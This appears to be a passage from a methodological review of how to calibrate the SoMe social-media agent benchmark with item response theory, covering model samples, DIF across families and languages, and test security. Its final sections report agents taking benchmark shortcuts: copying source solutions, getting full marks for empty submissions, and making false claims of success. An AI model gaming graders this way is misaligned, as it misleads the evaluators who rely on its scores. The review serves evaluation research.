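The 4 in the formula is 1/0.25, the lowest possible noise in a single answer. If σ is 1, 13 models with one run each give an error of 0.62. Five runs each reduce it to 0.37, and more runs can't bring it below 0.28. Running 65 different models once takes as many answers as running 13 models five times, but gives an error of 0.28. If models had no quirks, reruns would be as good as new models. Nobody has published an estimate of σ for SoMe, but a few repeated runs would be enough for a first guess. Closely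 related models may share quirks and so add less than the formula suggests.

Takayama and Shimizu studied another way to get more information from each model. When a multiple-choice question is scored as right or wrong, a model that gives the right option a probability of 51% and a model that gives it 99% both score 1. Recording the probability preserves the difference. Their method combines these probabilities with ordinary right-or-wrong answers in the same IRT model.

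In their simulations, with 100 items and between 25 and 1,000 models, the error in the item estimates fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. This held for both right-or-wrong answers and probabilities, though probabilities gave smaller errors throughout. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers helped slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. But adding models with right-or-wrong answers to 100 models with probabilities at first made the item estimates worse, because the method gives noisy and precise answers equal weight.

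The fifty-to-a-hundred ratio doesn't hold in general, though. Takayama and Shimizu chose how noisy the simulated probabilities would be without basing this on real models. They also assumed that both kinds of answer have the same expected value, which may not be true of real data. For example, a model that gives the right option a 60% probability on every question has an accuracy of 100% if it always picks the most likely option.

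Something like this happened when Takayama and Shimizu combined two public sources of MMLU results, with 6,544 model entries in all. The 22 models that appeared in both sources tended to get higher ability estimates from the right-or-wrong answers than from the probabilities. Most of the overall gap in scores closed when Takayama and Shimizu counted only each model's most likely option. Even with thousands of models, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions had an estimated discrimination of 0, so the answers could not be used to place those questions on the scale.

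Probabilities are less useful for agents. Some companies don't release them, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability for its answer. An agent's confidence also depends on what it finds. In the tap-water example, the model might give "false" a probability of 99% after reading the utility's notice and 40% in a run where it never found the notice. The share of successful runs would capture this variation, but measuring it requires running the agent several times.

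### How difficulty is spread across 25 benchmarks

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about small samples of models. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, they estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks, mostly with 12 models, to check whether the questions cover the whole range from easy to hard.

An uneven spread of question difficulty can hide differences between models. Suppose two models both get 90% of easy questions right, but one gets 60% of hard questions right and the other 40%. If nine tenths of the questions are easy, their averages are 87% and 85%. If half are easy, the averages are 75% and 65%.

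Sun and colleagues rescaled each benchmark so that its easiest question is at 0 and its hardest at 1. They then measured the average distance the questions would have to move to be evenly spread, and the widest gap between neighbouring questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average distance from an even spread | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceQA (science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
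| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| GAIA (agent tasks) | 165 | 0.084 | 0.051 |
| SWE-bench-Mini (agent tasks) | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 |
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |

In 10 of the 25 benchmarks, the average distance from an even spread was at least 0.10, and 8 had a gap of at least 0.10. ScienceQA has the most questions but also the most uneven spread, so size alone doesn't guarantee good coverage. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, whether an even spread is desirable depends on what the benchmark is for. A mostly easy benchmark may well suit a platform where most rumours are easy to check.

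The gaps are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues prove that if an AI model improves only within a gap, a benchmark can miss the improvement completely, however often the model repeats the test. This is correct as a worst case, but they estimated the difficulties with a Rasch-type model, in which any gain in ability raises the chance of success on every question. An improvement confined to one narrow band of difficulty would contradict that assumption. If the Rasch-type model is roughly right, the gain will also show up in results on questions on either side of the gap.

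They also tried to fill the gaps by having a language model rewrite existing questions until the new versions had the missing difficulty. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the sum of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. They estimated the difficulty of the old and new questions from the same models, so any quirks in those models could affect both sets of estimates.

### Whether 12 models are enough

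Sun and colleagues chose 12 models by dividing a public leaderboard into ten tiers, picking one model at random from each, and adding one from the top and one from the bottom. The models range from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and each answered every question between 4 and 32 times.

To check the estimates, they removed one model at a time and refitted the difficulties with the other 11. Across the 21 benchmarks they checked, the new difficulties correlated with the original ones at 0.993 on average, and the lowest benchmark average was 0.972. They concluded that 12 models are enough for stable estimates.

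These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each new fit uses 11 of the original fit's 12 models. Even if questions had no common difficulty and each model's result on each question were pure chance, difficulties estimated as simple averages over models would have an expected correlation of √(11/12), or 0.957, between the two fits.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in the estimated difficulties is noise. For an average correlation r, the share is

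$$\text{noise share} = 11\left(\frac{1}{r^2}-1\right)$$

For r = 0.993 this is about 16%, which is quite good. For the lowest value, 0.972, from a benchmark of logic puzzles about the order of five objects, it is about 64%. The formula may overstate the noise because it treats all models as equally influential, which an IRT fit doesn't. Comparing two groups of six models with no model in common would be a fairer test.

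Twelve varied models with repeated runs can probably separate the easier questions from the harder ones in most benchmarks. This is compatible with what Jiang and colleagues found. Their simulations compare estimates with the true values, whereas removing one model and refitting shows only whether the estimates are stable. Stable estimates can still be wrong, because a prior that pulls every estimate toward 0 would do so in every fit.

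The case for using 12 models is also weakest for agent benchmarks, the kind most relevant to SoMe. For the four agent benchmarks, Sun and colleagues used existing results from 15 to 66 models, with one run per task, and did not repeat the removal test. SoMe's 13 models weren't chosen to cover an even range of abilities, and most of its questions allow guessing.

### Whether a simpler model is also a truer one

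Sun and colleagues used the simplest IRT model, with one difficulty per question and a fixed allowance for guessing on multiple-choice questions. They compared it with a version that also estimates each question's discrimination. The simpler model had a better BIC, a score that penalizes extra parameters, on 21 of the 25 benchmarks. On the other four, the more complex model had sampling problems. Models with two or three abilities mostly failed to converge.

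This supports using the simple model with so few test takers, but it doesn't show that all questions discriminate equally or that one ability is enough. Twelve test takers may be too few to estimate a more complicated model. A tester who uses the simple model for SoMe should therefore avoid concluding which questions are most informative.

Hardy and colleagues avoid a full IRT model when the aim is only to find faulty questions. For each pair of questions, their method measures how much of the variation in results on one can be explained by a rule under which doing better on the other never lowers the expected result. It makes this value negative if success on one question goes with failure on the other, then averages each question's values over all its pairs. A question with a wrong answer key tends to get a low or negative average, because better models fail it. On three AI benchmarks and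 two human tests, the method was consistently among the best at ranking faulty questions first, and they report that it stays robust with few test takers and many questions.

Such a check doesn't estimate difficulty, but researchers could run it on SoMe's misinformation task, where some claims that Snopes rated "mostly true" may be labeled "true". With 13 models, the check would also flag some sound questions by chance, so people would have to review the flagged questions.

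### The missing answers

None of these methods can work from SoMe's published scores, because averages don't show which questions each model got right. Suppose 13 models each score 50% on 4,000 questions. The same averages could arise in two ways. The models may all have answered the same 2,000 questions correctly, so half the questions are very easy for them and half are very hard. Or about half the models may have answered each question correctly, so all the questions are similarly difficult. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that a rigorous science of AI evaluation needs results for each item.

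The public release by Xue and colleagues contains the questions, the archive and the scripts for running and scoring agents. It also has a results folder, but the release's description doesn't mention any answers from the 13 models. Publishing those answers would take Xue and colleagues little work if they still have the files. Otherwise, other researchers could rerun the 11 open models, but not GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash if those are no longer available.

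A new calibration would be better with more models and fewer questions. With the same total of 232,297 answers, 100 models could each answer about 2,300 questions, which could reduce the smallest possible error from 0.55 to 0.20. Finding 100 suitable models may be difficult, and weak ones often fail to finish. If unfinished queries counted as wrong answers, a question's "difficulty" would partly measure how often it triggers a tool error, so the analyst should record unfinished queries and wrong answers separately.

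Predicting difficulty from the features of a question would need fewer answers. In the simplest version, the difficulty of question i is

$$b_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots + \varepsilon_i$$

The x values could include the number of relevant posts in the archive and the language of the question. Thousands of questions share the same few β values, so even 13 models provide a lot of data about them. Quirks that the models share across similar questions would still distort the estimates.

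On software and research tasks from the evaluation group METR, Liu, Gala and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time a person needs predicts estimated difficulty with an R² of 0.81. If true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, such a predictor leaves an error of about 0.44, less than the 0.55 that remains at best when difficulty is estimated from 13 models. Human time would probably predict difficulty less well on SoMe. METR's tasks range from single steps to long projects, which makes a high R² easier to get, and guessing whether somebody liked a post can be hard even though it takes little time. Sun and colleagues list other approaches, such as asking a language model which of two questions is harder, or estimating difficulty from a model's internal representations.

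Whichever method SoMe's maintainers choose, they could first run a small version of the simulations by Jiang and colleagues. They would invent plausible difficulties, simulate answers from 13 models with abilities in two clusters, fit the IRT model and count how often it puts questions in the right order. They should also include quirks and shared errors in the simulated answers, because data generated from a perfect Rasch model will make a Rasch analysis look better than it is.

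## Whether a task is equally hard for every model family and language

A difficulty estimate from 13 models relies on two assumptions about them. The models should be separate draws from a population, so that each adds information of its own, and a question should have one difficulty that applies to all of them. Companies train their models on much of the same text and sometimes build one model from another, so either assumption could fail. (The calculations from SoMe's scores in this section are new.)

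### When two models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested the first assumption with multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so they looked only at questions both models got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On a leaderboard of 349 models from the company Hugging Face, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

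With accuracy held constant, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and by 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only data set that consistently recorded it. Accuracy made a bigger difference than a shared developer on Helm, where the regression predicts 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. The same change in accuracy adds only about 5 points on the Hugging Face questions. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

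Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Some wrong options are tempting to any test taker, and where the answer key is wrong, good models that choose the right answer will be marked as making the same error.

### How many independent models 13 models are worth

Effective sample size turns such overlap into a number of independent test takers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

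Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. The n models count in full if ρ is 0 and as a single model if ρ is 1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent models. At the same correlation, SoMe's 13 models would be equivalent to 13/(1 + 12 × 0.391), or 2.3, and adding more models could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or 2.6.

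This does not make calibrating SoMe hopeless, because Kohli was studying a different problem, how far to trust a majority vote. Errors also correlate when some items are harder than others, and calibration is meant to estimate those differences. In Kohli's comparison with people, panels of ten were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. Kohli drew their labels independently from the 100 available for each item, so their errors could correlate only because some items were harder than others. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) values five models at 1.6 independent ones, but it calculates this from how often their votes coincide, so five perfect models would have counted as one.

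A calibration requires an estimate of how correlated the models' answers remain after allowing for each question's difficulty and each model's ability. This correlation is most likely to appear between closely related models. Xue and colleagues tested 13 models, including three Qwen3 models, a fourth built on Qwen3-8B, two Llama models and two GLM-4 models, so 8 of the 78 possible pairs are from the same family. If the remaining correlation is 0.5 within families and 0 between them, the average over all pairs is 0.05, and the 13 models provide as much information as 8.0 independent ones. If models in the same family gave identical answers, that figure would fall to 5.8.

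SoMe's effective number of models may be closer to 13. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. Shared difficulty affects both correlations, so the difference of 0.05 is a better guide to what models in the same family have in common, and it would give SoMe about 12 effective models. Kohli had only two same-family pairs, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its 15 models made similar mistakes when estimating rough quantities, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

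Replacing some of SoMe's Qwen models with models from other companies might therefore add little precision. It would still make the difficulty estimates less skewed toward Qwen, because a question that suits four of the 13 models looks easier than it is for the rest. Errors that all current models share are harder to fix. They don't distort comparisons among those models, but they do matter when someone applies the same estimates to next year's models or to people.

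### Comparing groups of equal ability

If Qwen models label a certain rumour correctly more often than Llama models do, they may be better at judging rumours in general. So an analyst checking for differential item functioning (DIF) compares only test takers of equal ability.

To use the Mantel–Haenszel method, analysts sort test takers into bands by total score and compare the groups within each band. If Qwen models with totals near 60% succeed on the rumour 80% of the time and Llama models with similar totals succeed 50% of the time, their odds of success are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, which gives an odds ratio of 4. Analysts then combine the ratios from all the bands. Another method is to estimate each item's difficulty separately in the two groups, place both sets of estimates on one scale and subtract. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) applied this method to a physics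 test. An odds ratio of 4 corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 logits. Unfair items can distort the total score used for matching, so analysts often remove suspicious items from the total and repeat the comparison.

This kind of analysis requires many test takers. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) used items answered by an average of about 1,300 boys and 1,400 girls, and left out any item with fewer than 100 of either. About 3% of the items favoured boys and 3% favoured girls. SoMe has four Qwen-based models and nine others. Even in the best case, the difference between a question's estimated difficulty for the two groups would have a standard error of 1.2 logits, so only a very large gap would stand out, such as a 24% chance of success for one group and 76% for the other. Finding unfair questions in SoMe would therefore require many more models, as well as the published answers of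 each one.

### Close rankings between model families

In September 2026, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) reported on five benchmarks, each with answers from at least 1,823 open models, which was enough to compare the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. Zheng and Yang adjusted for many dimensions of ability and kept the half of the items on which equally able families differed least. To avoid choosing items and judging them with the same data, they split the models by the account that had uploaded them, chose items with one half and ranked the models in the other.

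The overall rankings hardly changed, since only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. Pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped much more often. The table shows how often these close pairs swapped, and how often they swapped when Zheng and Yang kept a random half of the items with the same mix of subjects and difficulty.

| Benchmark | Swaps with the low-DIF half (%) | Swaps with a random half (%) |
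| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1 | 18.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1 | 25.2 |
| MMLU | 40.7 | 16.3 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9 | 11.4 |
| WinoGrande | 33.8 | 34.7 |

Differences between model families explain only part of the extra rank swaps on the first four benchmarks. Closely ranked models from the same family also swapped places about 10 percentage points more often than with random halves, so selecting items this way disturbs close rankings in general. Closely ranked models from different families swapped a further 7 to 18 percentage points more often.

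Many of the same items showed family differences in both halves of the data, so the differences aren't just noise. But no family gained on every benchmark, so the results don't show that benchmarks in general favour one family, such as Llama. Zheng and Yang also didn't find out what made an item suit one family. Two language models compared the content of high-DIF items with that of similar items, without knowing which were which, and found no reliable difference.

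SoMe's top three models, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen3-32B and Kimi-K2, are in this kind of near tie. They come from three companies, and their averages lie within one point of each other. If SoMe behaved like the first four benchmarks, each pair would have roughly a one in three chance or more of swapping places on a low-DIF half of its questions. That assumption may well be wrong, because all five benchmarks consist of fixed questions without tools, but the estimate is still a reason to call the three models tied.

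### The same question in another language

Translating an item can also change it. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 open models the same questions in several languages and estimated the item parameters separately for each language. The questions came from two benchmarks, MGSM (250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (400 knowledge questions in seven languages).

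Difficulty was the most consistent parameter across languages. Its rank order correlated at about 0.5 on average between two languages, compared with 0.35 for guessing and 0.10 for discrimination. Small samples don't explain the low correlation for discrimination, because its estimates still correlated at 0.61 when the researchers split the models into two groups within one language. An item that separates strong models from weak ones in English may therefore do so poorly in Chinese.

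They also tested for DIF relative to English. They used the quarter of the items with the most stable ranks to put both languages on one scale, then tested the rest. On average, 48% of the tested mathematics problems and 32% of the tested knowledge questions had shifted significantly in difficulty. For Chinese, 26% of the tested knowledge questions had shifted, which is about a fifth of all the knowledge questions if none in the stable quarter shifted.

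Dhar and colleagues conclude that scientific questions translate better because their order of difficulty changes less between languages. But in their DIF results, science, technology and mathematics had the highest share of shifted items of the six subject areas (45%), and the humanities had the lowest (24%). It would therefore be risky to assume that only cultural questions are unsafe to translate.

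As with model families, model rankings changed less between languages than the difficulty of individual questions did. When half of the questions were chosen by their difficulty in one language and used to rank unseen models in another, the median correlation with the full ranking was 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for knowledge. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so translation may affect larger models less.

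### Weibo posts and American political claims

SoMe's Chinese and English questions are harder to compare because they belong to different tasks and aren't translations of each other. The published scores still allow a rough check. If the Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, benefited from Chinese text in general, they should do relatively well on all four user tasks. The table compares them with two American models that also finish nearly all their queries.

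| Task | Main language | Three Qwen3 models (average) | GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B (average) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation detection | English | 45.8 | 50.2 | −4.4 |
| Behaviour prediction | Chinese | 65.0 | 55.5 | +9.5 |
| Comment simulation | Chinese | 54.2 | 52.7 | +1.5 |
| Emotion analysis | Chinese | 33.3 | 32.2 | +1.2 |
| Content recommendation | Chinese | 62.0 | 61.5 | +0.5 |

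The first two rows are consistent with a language effect, but the last is not. Content recommendation uses the same pool of users and almost the same question as behaviour prediction, yet the lead nearly disappears. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 are also Chinese models, and they scored no higher than the American pair on behaviour prediction. Something more specific probably helped Qwen3 on that task, such as how readily it answers "yes". Checking each model's answers would settle this quickly.

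A language effect, if one existed, wouldn't necessarily be unfair. On Chinese platforms the comment "666" is praise, and fans may repost everything a star announces to push it up the charts. A model that doesn't know these customs will misjudge the users. The questions would show a real weakness to a company that wants to understand Weibo users, but they are a poor basis for saying that the model can't understand people. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) gives the usual rule that an item with DIF can stay if the second skill it requires is part of what the test is supposed to measure, and should otherwise be removed.

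The remedy is often to report two scores instead of deleting items. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. With a single score for ability, a strict test flagged 13 of the 398 items for DIF. When the researchers scored three types of request separately, it flagged only one. Most of the apparently unfair items therefore reflected a difference in the models' profiles across types of request. Some smaller differences remained. A looser test, which should flag about 5% of items by chance, flagged 24% with the single score and still flagged 14% among the standard requests.

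To separate knowledge of slang from understanding of people, researchers could give models some of SoMe's emotion items twice, once as they are and once with a note explaining the slang and customs in the posts. If the note closes a gap between two model families, missing knowledge caused the gap. If the gap stays the same, the weaker family probably has trouble with the inference itself. Translating the items in both directions would also help, but a translator who rendered "666" as "awesome" would remove the difficulty under study.

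### The case against giving AI human tests

People and models differ far more than two model families do. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers shouldn't treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait. The makers of a personality or intelligence test choose its items and interpret its scores using a statistical model fitted to a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues compare giving such a test to an AI model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which can produce a number even though the robot has no pulse.

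Their main requirement is measurement invariance:

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

Once the trait ξ is known, the distribution F of the answers X should not depend on the group g. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when a single item violates this condition.

Sühr and colleagues had GPT-4 complete a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. One item is about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%, and the item wasn't strongly related to any of the other four traits either. They had to leave out 18 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

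Average scores can hide such a failure. Suppose a model always answers "agree a little", which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Typically, half of the items for a trait are reverse-scored, so the same answer counts as 2 on those items and the model's average is 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.9 to 3.7, so this model would seem to have an ordinary human personality.

The GPT-4 experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because the human loading describes differences among 470 people, while GPT-4's describes differences among 100 runs of one model. One person who took the questionnaire 100 times might well fail the same comparison, since a trait that explains differences between people doesn't necessarily explain one person's changes from day to day. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is debatable. Many different models, each answering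 once, would be a closer parallel to the human sample.

Their general point doesn't depend on this experiment. A human test leaves out whatever its makers could take for granted in people. Hardly anyone who passes the bar exam invents court cases, so the exam doesn't need to check for it. GPT-4 passed the exam too, and Sühr and colleagues describe how a Wyoming judge later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases an AI had made up.

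### Models as a population of their own

Researchers can accept this argument and still use psychometrics by calibrating tests on models instead of people. Sühr and colleagues also want tests designed for AI, so the disagreement is mainly over whether today's models are a suitable population for calibration.

Models differ from one another in systematic ways. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance, though shared growth in size and training could produce much of that. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires and found a single component that explained 47% of the variance. This component partly reflected how readily a model endorses statements about feelings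 and bodily experiences, so the structure of the answers differed from the one the questionnaires' makers intended.

A questionnaire written for models can avoid such statements. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* (2026) describes one that uses phrases such as "I tend to" instead of "I feel". Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered it 30 times each. The researchers found five factors in half of the runs and kept the other half to confirm them. They also had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests, and found a gap between how the models described themselves and how they behaved. A test calibrated on the right population must therefore still predict behavior to be valid.

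More fundamentally, Kearns doubts whether language models form a population at all. Companies release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the set of models changes much faster than human abilities do. Jung and colleagues declined to run a factor analysis on their 17 models because they thought its assumptions didn't hold. Most of the thousands of models on public leaderboards are also variants of a few originals.

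These doubts matter less when a tester only wants to compare the agents a platform could buy this year, because the tester can list those agents and treat the list as the population. Samples of models can also support some generalizations, since the family patterns that Zheng and Yang found in one half of their models partly recurred in the other half. Someone would have to recalibrate the test as new models arrive, perhaps every few months. A claim about the social skill of language models in general would need a population that nobody has yet defined.

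### What human scores can still show

Human norms are least useful when a score's meaning depends on the trait behind it. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini answer a standard anxiety questionnaire as therapy clients. When the "therapist" was warm, 80% of sessions produced scores in the range that indicates moderate or severe anxiety in people. With a neutral therapist, none did. Khadangi and colleagues use the human ranges only as reference points, not for diagnosis. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared models' answers to Chinese and English versions of psychological scales and found that changing the language can also change the result.

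Percentiles have a similar weakness. An agent at the 90th percentile of human test takers got more questions right than 90% of them, but the rank doesn't show that it can do what those people can do. Suppose a human moderator and an agent both label 70% of rumours correctly. The moderator misses the ones that most people find hard, while the agent's mistakes are scattered among easy and hard ones. Given a batch of easy rumours, the moderator will probably do much better than 70% and the agent won't.

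Comparing people and agents on the same task is safer, because it doesn't require them to share a trait. If moderators label 85% of next month's rumours correctly and an agent labels 80%, the platform knows the moderators are more accurate on those rumours, however each reaches its answers. Human answers can also reveal bad questions. When experienced users of a platform all reject the stored answer, it is probably wrong.

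A human baseline would be most useful on SoMe's user tasks. Researchers could ask regular Weibo users, and Chinese readers who have never used Weibo, to answer a few hundred comment simulation questions. Kimi-K2 scored 58 on that task. If regular users scored 60, the archive would probably contain little that identifies a commenter, and Kimi-K2 would be close to human performance. If they scored 85, Kimi-K2 would be far behind. The gap between the two groups of people would also give a first estimate of how much the task depends on knowing Weibo's customs.

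## Fixed tasks, repeated use and shortcuts in agent benchmarks

Recalibrating a test for each new generation of agents does not refresh its questions, and questions wear out with use. Exam publishers keep theirs secret, limit retakes and regularly replace one version of a test, called a form, with another. NCME's *position statement on test security* (2019) wants testing programs to prevent security breaches and to follow up on possible ones. SoMe, by contrast, is a public download. Anyone can read the questions, run an agent on them every day and report only the best result. (The calculations in this section are new, except where a source is named.)

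Once a benchmark is published, its questions and answers can enter training data, and scores then partly measure memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for this problem in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that supplies much of the evidence on scaffolds. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem.

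Developers who keep the questions out of training can still fit an agent to them. If a team tries fifty prompts and keeps whichever changes raise the score, some of those changes will help only with those questions. The agent will probably score lower on new questions of the same kind.

Repeated attempts can raise the best score even if the agent never improves. An agent that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin scores 50% on average, but its best score in ten attempts at a 200-question test will average about 55%. With 4,000 questions, as in SoMe's comment simulation, that best score will average only about 51%. Real agents repeat many of their answers from one run to the next, so they gain less.

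A single success also doesn't show that an agent can complete a task reliably. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined 180 passes on Terminal-Bench. In 68 cases, the agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same task over five runs. This can happen without anyone picking the good runs, since an agent with a 60% chance of passing a task will fail 40% of reruns on average. Only 76 of the 180 passes were consistent across runs and met three other conditions: the benchmark's grader gave the same result again, the agent had worked out its answer, and it had not made a seriously false claim of success.

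### A score that requires the skill

An agent may not need practice or luck to score well if the test allows a shortcut. In July 2026, Shao, Chen and colleagues published *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, an audit of 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks. They use "protocol" for everything between the task and the score, including what the agent can see and change, what feedback it gets and how the grader awards credit. They call a protocol valid if an agent needs the intended capability to succeed.

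This is narrower than validity in Messick's sense, since a benchmark consisting only of storm rumours could still have a flawless protocol. It is also too strict for yes-or-no tasks, where an agent can succeed by guessing. For those tasks, it would be more sensible to require that an agent can't score reliably above chance without the capability.

Whether a behaviour is a shortcut depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. In Frontier Science, one of the audited benchmarks, agents are supposed to derive scientific results. An agent that finds the source paper and copies its solution gets a misleading score, though doing the same would be good work on a test of literature search. Looking up a published fact-check is a shortcut on a test of weighing evidence, but a moderator would want an agent to do it.

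Shao and colleagues looked for runs in which the protocol exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. GPT-5.5 judged selected evidence from the logs and had to cite the passages it relied on, which the researchers checked against the records. An agent that opened a hidden file but didn't use it did not count. An empty submission that received full marks did count, even though the agent had exploited nothing, because the score was still misleading.

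The judge did fairly well on 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also labelled. It caught 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent copied the source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which it derived the answer. In the remaining three runs, the model recalled the answer without using any tools. The audit treats such cases as out of scope, so it doesn't measure how much agents' results depend on leaked training data.

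### How often agents took shortcuts

| Runs | Audited | Positive | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 | 67% |
| AutoLab (research and engineering tasks) | 36 | 24 | 67% |
| Five sets of runs preselected as suspicious | 478 | 55 | 12% |
| Four other sets with at least one positive run | 557 | 21 | 4% |
| Five sets with none | 820 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 2,385 runs, 431 (18%) were positive, but this figure is a poor guide to agent benchmarks in general. About three quarters of the positive runs came from Frontier Science, whose 494 runs are only the successful ones out of 960. Five sets, including those from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, contain runs that someone had already found suspicious.

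The two figures of 67% also measure different things. On Frontier Science, 67% is the share of successful runs with misleading scores (65% for GPT-5.5 and 70% for Kimi-k2.6, the two models tested). The true share may be above 80%, since the judge missed about a quarter of the copied solutions in the labelled sample. On AutoLab, 67% is the share of tasks that contained a shortcut. In two of the four AutoLab cases that Shao and colleagues describe in detail, the agent did the work properly without using the shortcut.

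Four of the five sets with no positive runs come from internal benchmarks. Private tasks may well be harder to get around. But several of the auditors work for Tencent, which appears to own those benchmarks, so an outside check would be more convincing.

To measure the effect on scores, Shao and colleagues subtract the score an agent earns without the shortcut from the score it earns with it:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

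They could calculate this gap in only five cases, where it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gap was for the empty submission that received full marks. The smallest was for Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.85 and the others averaged 0.40. Two of the cases came from another team's report on its own benchmark, and one came from a test that Shao and colleagues had built to demonstrate a flaw. These cases show that a shortcut can account for most of a score, but they were chosen because a comparison existed, so they can't show how large the gap typically is.

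### Possible shortcuts in SoMe

Shao and colleagues classify shortcuts by where they enter the protocol. Nobody has published such an audit of SoMe, but its design suggests where shortcuts might occur.

| Source of the shortcut | Possible form in SoMe |
| --- | --- |
| Published answers | Models may remember PolitiFact's and Snopes' verdicts, though agents can't search the web during the test |
| Information that should be hidden | The repost an agent has to predict may still be in the archive |
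| A pattern in how the items were made | Random "no" posts often differ in topic from what the user likes |
| Feedback from the grader | Developers can score an agent as often as they want and adjust it each time |
| Faults in the scoring | An agent that can't open a profile but answers "no" anyway is right half the time |

Xue and colleagues could easily test the second possibility by removing the target interaction from the archive, running the same agents again and subtracting the new scores from the old ones. Replacing the questions would not be enough, because if the new items also used random "no" posts, agents could still score well by matching topics, even if no model had seen the items before.

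### Three ways an old question changes

The difficulty of a social media question also changes over time, even if the question is left alone. SoMe's event questions cover days in 2025, and a model trained a year later may know from ordinary news coverage how those events turned out. An old question can therefore become easier because its answer leaked or models have learned more about the world. It can also become harder to get right because the stored answer is out of date.

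| Effect | What happens to scores | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked answer | They rise on this question but not on new ones of the same kind | Change the evidence so that a different answer is correct |
| Ordinary learning | They rise on this question and on others about the same events | Ask unpublished questions about those events |
| Stale answer key | They fall for agents that give the right answer | Have experts answer the question again |

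Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 questions right. Its successor gains six points from leaked answers and six from better knowledge of the events, but loses twelve because the answer key is out of date. The successor also scores 70, so comparing the totals reveals none of these changes.

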